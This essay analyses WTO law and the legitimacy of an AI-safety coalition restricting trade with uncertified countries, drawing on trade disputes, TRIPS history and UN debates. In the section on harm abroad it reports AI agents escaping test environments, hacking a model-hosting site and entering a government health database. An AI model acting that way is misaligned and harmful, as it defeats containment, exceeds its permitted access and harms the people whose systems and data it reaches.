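An AI coalition could copy most of these corrections. It could accept different laws that work equally well, give every country similar notice and let an independent body review refusals. The last correction, letting individual producers qualify, is harder to combine with jurisdictional certification, which assesses countries to keep foreign inspectors away from developers' secrets. A well-run laboratory in a badly regulated country is in the same position as the boat with the approved equipment. To be reasonably safe from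 legal challenge, the coalition would have to let that laboratory qualify on its own, which would give its government less reason to improve regulation.

Trager and colleagues' option of making the trade bans a condition of certification would be even harder to defend. A country that supervised its own developers perfectly could still lose its certificate for buying AI services from an uncertified country, even though those purchases would not make its exports more dangerous. Trager and colleagues' appendix does not discuss Shrimp–Turtle.

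In *EC–Seal Products*, Canada and Norway challenged an EU ban on seal products. The EU had adopted the ban because many Europeans found the hunts cruel, but it made an exception for traditional Inuit hunts. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that concern for animals is a matter of public morals and that the ban was necessary to address it. The EU still lost because it had not applied the ban even-handedly. In practice the exception benefited hunters in Greenland far more than Canadian Inuit, and the EU had not explained how the exception fitted with the aim of preventing cruelty.

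Sekine suggests that governments could likewise defend AI rules on fundamental rights as protecting public morals. The case also shows that favouring friendly countries can make an otherwise legal ban illegal. Suppose the coalition exempted American models because its hospitals relied on them, but excluded Chinese models whose developers had the same gaps in testing. The exemption would have nothing to do with safety, so China would have strong grounds for a complaint.

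In *EC–Biotech* (2006), a WTO panel agreed with the United States, Canada and Argentina that Europe had stopped approving new genetically modified crops between 1999 and 2003, and found that this had caused undue delay. It also ruled against bans in six European countries. Those governments argued that the science was too uncertain, but the EU's scientific committees had assessed the same products and found no reason for a ban. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe.

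The agreement the panel applied covers food safety and animal and plant health, not AI, but the panel's reasoning is still a warning for AI safety conditions. The TBT agreement has a similar rule against slow assessment procedures, so an IAIO that left a country's application undecided for years could expose its members to a complaint. A government that rejects a model as too uncertain should also be able to explain why its own testing institute's findings do not resolve the doubt.

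A government could more easily cite uncertainty to defend restrictions on AI, because experts disagree about the dangers and the tests are unreliable. In the asbestos case, the Appellate Body said that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A ban with a review date would be easier to defend than a permanent one.

In **US–Gambling**, which also involved the exceptions, the Appellate Body accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order, because online betting made organised crime, fraud and gambling by children harder to control. It held that the United States did not have to try talks with Antigua first, since their outcome was uncertain. But another American law seemed to let domestic companies take bets on horse races remotely, so the United States had not shown that it treated foreign and domestic suppliers alike.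 A could therefore lose the case because of any loophole for its own developers, such as a licence it rarely checks.

### The security exception

Trager and colleagues also rely on the security exceptions, which let a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. They emphasise the word "considers", which seems to leave the decision to the government taking the action. The United States has long read the exception that way.

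In 2019 the panel in Russia–Traffic in Transit disagreed in part. Ukraine had complained that Russia restricted road and rail transit for Ukrainian goods on their way to Central Asia. Russia said the WTO had no authority to review the restrictions. The panel held that it could decide whether there was an "emergency in international relations", meaning armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability around a state. Political or economic differences were not enough. In an emergency, Russia could largely define its own security interests, as long as it acted in good faith and its measures were not implausible as protection for those interests. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had been in crisis since 2014.

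By this standard, a permanent ban covering dozens of uncertified countries would ordinarily fail, since most of those countries are not in a crisis with the coalition. A short ban on one country's models after an AI-driven attack on a power grid would have a much better chance. Sekine points out that the panel in a later case, about American labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong, did not think an emergency must always concern defence or military interests. But that panel also ruled against the United States, which appealed.

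Another part of the exception covers supplies for the military, and it might protect controls on some advanced chips. In December 2022 China opened a WTO complaint about American chip controls, and the United States replied that trade panels should not judge national security. No panel has ruled on the complaint. The exception also covers action under the UN Charter. This would help if the UN Security Council ordered members to block dangerous AI, but the United States and China can each veto such an order.

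### AI rules that governments have already questioned

WTO members discuss most disputed regulations in committees and never litigate them. Under the TBT agreement, a government must notify other members of a draft technical regulation that could significantly affect trade and does not follow an international standard. Other members can comment on the draft, and can raise a "specific trade concern" if the reply doesn't satisfy them. Azevedo estimates that by July 2024 governments had notified about 500 measures on digital products and raised 51 concerns. Few of the notices dealt explicitly with AI.

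The EU notified the WTO of its draft AI Act in November 2021. In March 2022, China objected that the definition of an AI system was too broad and that inspectors should not have access to source code. The EU replied that its definition drew on an international one, and that inspectors could request code only if they gave reasons and needed it to check compliance. China later questioned the penalties and the procedures for assessing compliance. The final law has a different definition, closer to the international one, but it still provides for conditional access to source code, compliance assessments and large fines.

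A 2026 dispute comes closer to jurisdictional certification. The EU's proposed revision of its Cybersecurity Act would identify "countries posing cybersecurity concerns" in 18 sectors, based partly on "non-technical risks". The journalist Kanth reports that China attacked the plan in the WTO's services council in early June. Freight News' *Members address current trade tensions transparency at goods council meeting* also lists it among the new concerns in the goods council. China would presumably object to an AI certificate that depended on political trust too. Certification decisions backed by published test results and reasons would be easier to defend.

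The TBT committee also held a session on critical and emerging technologies, including AI, in 2025, according to Business and Maritime West Africa. Most frontier models cross borders as services, which get less scrutiny. The WTO says notices about services rules are relatively scarce.

### What a new WTO agreement would require

If governments wrote AI safety into the WTO treaty, as they did with patents, a country without the required law would be in breach and could face authorised retaliation. Without such a rule, a coalition that unilaterally imposes safety conditions on trade risks retaliation itself.

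Governments have several ways to change the rules, and most of them need near-universal support.

1. They can amend an existing agreement. If members cannot agree by consensus, two-thirds can vote to put an amendment forward. It takes effect once two-thirds of the 166 members, or 111, have accepted it, but an amendment that changes members' rights and duties normally binds only those that accept. Three-quarters of the members could then decide that a country which refuses may stay in the WTO only with their consent. That would recreate the pressure of 1994, but members have never done it.
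2. A smaller group can write its own agreement and ask to add it to the WTO's rules. As with the e-commerce text, every member must consent. A group of 127 members negotiated an agreement to make foreign investment easier, and India, South Africa and Turkey blocked it in 2024.
3. Members can grant a waiver. Since 2003 the Kimberley Process has required participating governments to trade rough diamonds only with one another, in order to keep out stones that finance wars. WTO members gave this scheme a waiver the same year and have renewed it since. A waiver formally needs three-quarters of the members, but in practice they seek consensus.
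4. Individual governments can add promises to their own GATS schedules, the lists of what they have opened. In 1997, 69 governments concluded a deal on telecommunications, and most of them promised in their schedules to have a regulator independent of the phone companies.

The Kimberley waiver is the best precedent for a trade ban based on certificates, but few governments had a reason to defend the diamonds it excluded, whereas the United States or China would have a very strong reason to defend its AI companies. The telecommunications deal is a more promising model for a minimum standard. Governments could make similar promises to require risk assessments and incident reports and to keep a competent regulator, and other members could bring a dispute against any government that broke its promise. These promises would not authorise anyone to ban AI from countries that had not made them.

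Azevedo sees no political will for new rules and would rather find out how much the existing ones cover. Soprana thinks governments need to adapt or clarify the rules for AI but expects this to be difficult. A coalition would probably have to impose AI safety conditions first and defend their legality afterwards.

### What happens without an Appellate Body

WTO members promised in 2022 to have a fully working dispute system by 2024 but missed the deadline. The Appellate Body still has no members, so A could block a panel ruling against it by appealing. A would keep its ban, and the uncertified country could not get permission to retaliate.

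The gap helps some coalitions more than others. Since 2020 a group of members has sent its appeals to arbitration instead. The group includes the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and China, but not the United States or India. In July 2025 its arbitrators ruled for the EU against China in a patent dispute. If the EU banned uncertified AI, China could therefore challenge the ban and get a binding ruling, but the United States could do so only if it and the EU agreed on a procedure.

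The United States would be more likely to respond with a tariff of its own, whatever a panel ruled. Since 2021, EU law has allowed the EU to impose penalties when it wins before a panel and the other side blocks the result with an appeal. Governments already restrict trade much more freely than they used to. A recent WTO monitoring report found that new measures, mostly restrictive, affected $2.64 trillion of imports, or 11.1 percent of the world total, over four times the previous figure. Some governments cited national or economic security to justify theirs.

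Even a working dispute system had limited power over a large country. The United States never opened its market to Antigua's betting companies. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to suspend intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year, far below the $3.4 billion it had requested. A small country would have the same difficulty if it lost access to a coalition's AI market or tried to enforce an AI safety promise against a superpower.

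## What an AI version would cost in legitimacy

A coalition could win its case at the WTO and still treat other countries unfairly. The legitimacy of an AI safety floor depends partly on who writes the rules, whether governments accept them freely, and who gains and who loses. Critics of TRIPS think it did badly on all three. An AI floor would have one argument in its favour that TRIPS lacked, which is that it could protect people from harm that begins in another country.

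### Conditions for a fair bargain

Drahos (2001), in *Negotiating Intellectual Property Rights*, names three conditions for what he calls democratic bargaining between states. All relevant interests must be represented, everyone involved must have full information about the consequences of the possible outcomes, and no party may coerce another. On coercion, he points out that someone robbed by a gunman would not call it a negotiation.

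These conditions don't require every country to attend every meeting or to gain equally. Drahos defends them partly on economic grounds. A good patent law balances rewards for inventors against costs for users, and he doubts that governments will find that balance if one side dominates the talks.

India and Brazil sent negotiators to the TRIPS talks, so the agreement seemed to meet the first condition. But Drahos describes widening circles of agreement that began with the United States and Europe, then took in Japan, and reached most developing countries late. The outcome mattered a great deal to those countries, since 49 of the 98 members of the Paris Convention did not allow patents on medicines in 1988.

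Some AI talks have started the same way. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, commitments from a 2026 summit led by France included a move towards a "harmonized, interoperable framework among advanced economies", though France also brought India, Kenya, Brazil and others into the discussions. In IPS's *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements*, three UN trade specialists found that the least-developed countries were generally absent from trade agreements that mention AI, with the exception of Cambodia, which has a deal with the United Arab Emirates. Many developing countries also lacked the expertise to negotiate AI provisions.

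Trager and colleagues think a small founding group may be necessary to reach agreement soon. Such a group is not unfair in itself, but it becomes unfair if countries that join later can't reopen the main choices.

Full information is harder to get for AI than it was for patents. A government in 1990 could study countries that already had drug patents. Nobody has seen what a worldwide testing duty would prevent, and developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may narrow this gap. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that the panel's 40 experts began a three-year term in February 2026. They can give every government the same account of the risks, but that account will lack whatever developers keep secret.

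Coercion is hard to define because refusing any trade deal means giving something up. One test is whether refusing would leave a country worse off than it is now. If a coalition offers Kenya free computing time in return for an AI safety law, Kenya can refuse and be no worse off. If the coalition instead threatens to cut Kenyan hospitals off from models they already use, refusing does leave Kenya worse off. By this test, a scheme that withdraws existing access to chips or markets is coercive, which leaves open whether it is wrong.

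### Harm to people in other countries

The case for pressuring countries over AI safety is that a country may set rules for its own affairs, but may not let its companies endanger people elsewhere who had no say. Similarly, few people would call a port unjust for turning away a leaking tanker, even though this puts pressure on the tanker's owner.

Such harm has already happened on a small scale. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped their test environments in July 2026 and hacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face. In September the prime minister of Australia, whose citizens had no vote on how the United States supervises OpenAI, revealed that one of the company's agents had got into a government database of health statistics.

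Future harm could be much worse. Trager and colleagues warn that someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical agent in one country and release it in another. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, told the Security Council that loss of control over AI was a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

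Patent rules seem to have had no comparable justification. When India refused to patent medicines, foreign companies lost sales, but nobody abroad became less safe. As Drahos notes, most countries import more intellectual property than they export, so higher standards moved income from them to foreign owners. Copying may also have reduced funding for drug research, but the poorest countries would have contributed little of it.

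This argument justifies less than a worldwide floor, however, because countries without a frontier developer create little of the danger. Pressing Niger to pass an AI safety law would protect outsiders only if a developer might otherwise move there. The argument applies most strongly to the United States, where OpenAI is based, and to China. Yet the American government is among the hardest to pressure. Its representative at the Security Council, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. If a coalition used tariffs only against countries too weak to resist, it could not convincingly claim to be acting against the danger.

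### Why governments might distrust the rules

Governments disagree about how large the danger is. Nigeria's vice president told the UN in September 2026, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." President Milei promised that Argentina would "not regulate preemptively" (both quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Scholefield and colleagues, who favour a treaty, accept that experts disagree about how likely or how near a loss of control is.

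Tests do not resolve the disagreement. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous in practice. For example, a model can answer hard biology questions without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. A coalition that banned every model that answered them might deny people a useful tool without preventing any harm.

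The incidents of 2026 make it hard to call the danger imaginary, but they are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. On this evidence, a duty to report incidents or guard against theft seems easy to justify, because the burden is small and governments can repeal it. Justifying a decision to cut a country off from AI would take much better evidence.

Even governments that accept the danger might distrust the people who write the rules. In *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?*, an extract from his book with Braithwaite, Drahos blames TRIPS on "a small group of men" who captured the American trade agenda. AI also carries a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself, because governments depend on developers for information.

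Leading developers are already proposing rules. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Security Council for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to evaluate frontier models. These ideas are sensible, and a company can benefit from a rule that is also good for the public.

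The benefit could still be large. Suppose testing and paperwork cost every frontier developer $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a challenger with $500 million would spend 10 percent. An exemption for small companies would help the challenger but leave its models untested. A testing subsidy would avoid that problem but would need funding.

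If the minimum standards required only what the largest developers already do, that would be one sign of capture. Standards that also included duties those developers would rather avoid, such as audits by someone they did not choose or liability for harm abroad, would be more credible. Somebody would have to argue for those duties, and Drahos, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, points out that large groups with small individual stakes organise badly. Patients who needed HIV drugs did eventually organise, but people whom an untested model might harm don't know that they are in that group.

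Safety rules can also disguise protectionism or an attempt to keep technology from a rival. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, condemned exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides and said AI must not become a "game for rich countries and rich people", according to the Chinese news report *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* (每经网, 2026). The dispute already includes certification. When the United States moved to set up a platform in Panama to certify and trace AI supply chains, China's foreign ministry responded by calling for openness and universal benefit.

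China has its own interests here, since its companies sell AI abroad and in July 2026 it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries, Mills reports. But its suspicion is reasonable, because Washington has never offered to lift its chip controls in return for safety rules. A coalition could address this by publishing in advance what a country must do to regain access, and by restoring access once the country has done it. If members kept a ban on a rival that had met every condition, other governments could fairly conclude that the ban was not about safety.

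### Who would lose access to AI

Disputes over access to AI could weaken the legitimacy of a safety agreement, as disputes over access to medicines weakened that of TRIPS. The effects would depend on what a coalition withheld.

| What a coalition withholds | Who would lose most | Uses at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models offered online | Countries with no comparable model of their own | Programming, research, translation, advice for doctors and teachers |
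| Advanced chips | Countries building data centres | Training models in local languages; running models on home soil |
| Cheap downloadable models | Universities, start-ups and clinics with small budgets | Adapting a model to local needs; keeping patient records in-house |

Many countries have few alternatives. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities as concentrated mainly in the United States and China. In August 2025, American models drew about 93 percent of visits to the main language-model websites and Chinese models about 6 percent, according to the think tank RAND. Those figures understate the importance of Chinese models, because people who download a model and run it themselves don't visit its developer's website.

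Downloadable models are the closest equivalent of generic drugs. An Indian manufacturer could work out how to copy an HIV pill, but a company in Nairobi can't reproduce a frontier model unless the developer publishes the weights. A ban on publishing weights would therefore take away poorer countries' cheapest source of AI. It would also stop people from removing a dangerous model's safeguards, so access and safety conflict more sharply here than they did for medicines, since a generic HIV pill was no more dangerous than the original.

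The losses would also be less direct than they were for patients without HIV drugs. The International Monetary Fund estimates that, under the right conditions, AI could enlarge sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4 percent over ten years, or roughly 0.4 percent a year, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The World Bank is far more hopeful, saying AI could compress a century of development into a decade if countries fix their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. On either view, a country without reliable power would gain little from a promise of access alone.

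Much of this loss is avoidable. A clinic that translates leaflets or a farm service that answers questions about crops doesn't need the most capable model. If the minimum standards applied only to models near the frontier, most everyday uses could continue whatever happened to a country's certificate. The low compute thresholds in some treaty proposals would affect many more users. But a high threshold becomes less safe over time, as developers learn to get dangerous capabilities from smaller training runs.

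Chips are harder to exempt because the same chips can serve a hospital or train a frontier model. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 close partners, mostly American allies, buy advanced American AI chips freely but capped sales to most other countries, including India and Poland. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. A country outside the favoured group could not join it by passing an AI safety law, and other governments have good reason to fear that a safety certificate would work the same way.

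### What developing countries and campaigners ask for

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), though CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 people and 163 countries. The Dialogue complements existing bodies and can't impose rules, but it gives countries outside the G7 a place to state their demands.

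EJIL: Talk! found little agreement on basic principles. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance based on human rights, but the joint statement by the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not use that term. The only recurring theme that seemed likely to produce commitments was access to the technology together with the ability to govern it. The co-chairs' summary, excerpted in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, says that countries need "capacity, not access alone".

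India had promoted a similar agenda in February 2026, when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Wider access to AI resources was one of the summit's seven themes, as was safe and trusted AI. In September its foreign minister defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", in a speech quoted by Jahangir and Hendrix. That principle is hard to reconcile with minimum standards that other countries write and enforce.

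Other leaders at the UN that month objected mainly to being excluded. Mia Mottley of Barbados said AI needed "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister said Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules" and linked this to the continent's minerals, some of which are used in AI hardware. According to Dunya News, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo said developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users".

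Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but its foreign minister warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he also backed the Chinese-led initiative for AI cooperation.

South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" and asks for a framework that shares the benefits. Two networks of civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, go further. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) calls for a "Global South-led AI paradigm", which is much more than taking part in negotiations led by others.

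Few of these speakers reject safety rules as such. Most want a say in making them and an assurance that safety won't be used as an excuse for exclusion. A coalition could give them much of what they want, though Argentina and Nigeria would need more persuading.

### Remedies and what they would give up

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that trade pressure can be combined with concessions to poorer countries. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, but gave developing members ten extra years to phase them out. China and India stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund for the costs of switching, and both had joined by 1992. The bargain was easier than one over AI would be, since companies could make substitutes for the chemicals and scientists could measure the ozone layer.

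An AI agreement could begin by placing most duties only on countries that host frontier developers. This would put the burden where the danger arises and spare many governments the kind of expense that TRIPS imposed on them. But it would also give careless developers a reason to move to an exempt country. To prevent that, each member could promise to forbid training runs above a set threshold until it had a working regulator or had borrowed one. The promise would cost little, but someone would have to watch for large data centres in countries without AI inspectors.

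Transition periods would help governments that need time to train staff. A ten-year wait like the one for medicine patents would be far too long for countries with a frontier developer, since ChatGPT is only four years old. Those countries could have perhaps a year, and others much longer. During any delay, a developer can legally do what the floor forbids. Trager and colleagues would also allow some lead time before requiring countries to adopt the trade bans.

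Shared monitoring would save small countries the cost of testing frontier models themselves, but it would give the testers the kind of influence that WIPO's trainers had over patent laws. Countries could reduce this influence by choosing among several testing institutes, but this would weaken security because more people would handle sensitive information about models. If the institutes shared only their conclusions, that information would be safer, but small countries would have to accept the conclusions without being able to check them.

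Voting rights raise a different problem. If each country had one vote, members without an AI industry could write rules that fall almost entirely on two or three other members, and those members would probably leave. Weighting votes by computing power would give control to the United States and China. Trager and colleagues propose a board with members from frontier states, other states, civil society and the technical community, but leave open how to divide power among them. The Montreal Protocol requires some decisions to win a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. A similar rule for AI would let either group block an urgent change. Technical staff could be allowed to tighten test methods between meetings, and members could reverse those changes later.

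Guaranteed access would most directly address Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping. The coalition could promise that any country meeting the standard may buy models and chips on the same terms as the founders, and that none will lose access without notice and a hearing. Members would give up a quick way to pressure other countries, and powerful systems would reach more governments that might misuse them. An exception for emergencies seems unavoidable, but it would be fairer if members had to suspend a dangerous model at home as well as abroad. Governments would also have to pay for some of the access, because companies may not serve poor markets even when they are free to sell there.

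Benefit sharing would give countries more than permission to buy. Trager and colleagues want the certifying body they propose, or a separate one, to share safe AI technology and spread its benefits. If frontier developers' revenue came to $100 billion a year and members collected 1 percent of it, they would raise $1 billion, enough to give each of 40 poor countries $25 million a year. Each country's annual share would exceed the total India committed over five years to modernising its patent office. Developers would resist the charge, and negotiations over who received the money could delay the safety rules.

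The form of the benefit also affects safety. If a poor country receives free use of a model over the internet, the provider can still watch for misuse and switch the model off. If it receives chips or weights, it depends less on the provider, but something can go wrong in more places. The first option is safer, but it would leave the Democratic Republic of Congo in much the position its foreign minister fears, as a user of technology designed elsewhere. A compromise would be for several countries to run shared computing centres, with outside monitoring of large training runs.

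Review clauses would let countries correct mistakes faster than they could under TRIPS, where a declaration on medicines took seven years. Scholefield and colleagues report proposals to revisit compute thresholds at least once a year, or even every couple of months. Frequent updates would keep the rules current as the technology changes but would be hard for a small ministry to follow. It would probably be enough for experts to adjust thresholds often and for governments to review the duties every two or three years.

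An expiry date is a stronger protection because the countries that want the rule must persuade the others to renew it. But it also gives opponents an easy way to end the rule, as the WTO's lapsed moratoriums showed. Governments could limit expiry to the trade penalties and keep the safety duties in force. A coalition would then have to justify the penalties every few years, but a government that expected them to lapse might simply wait.
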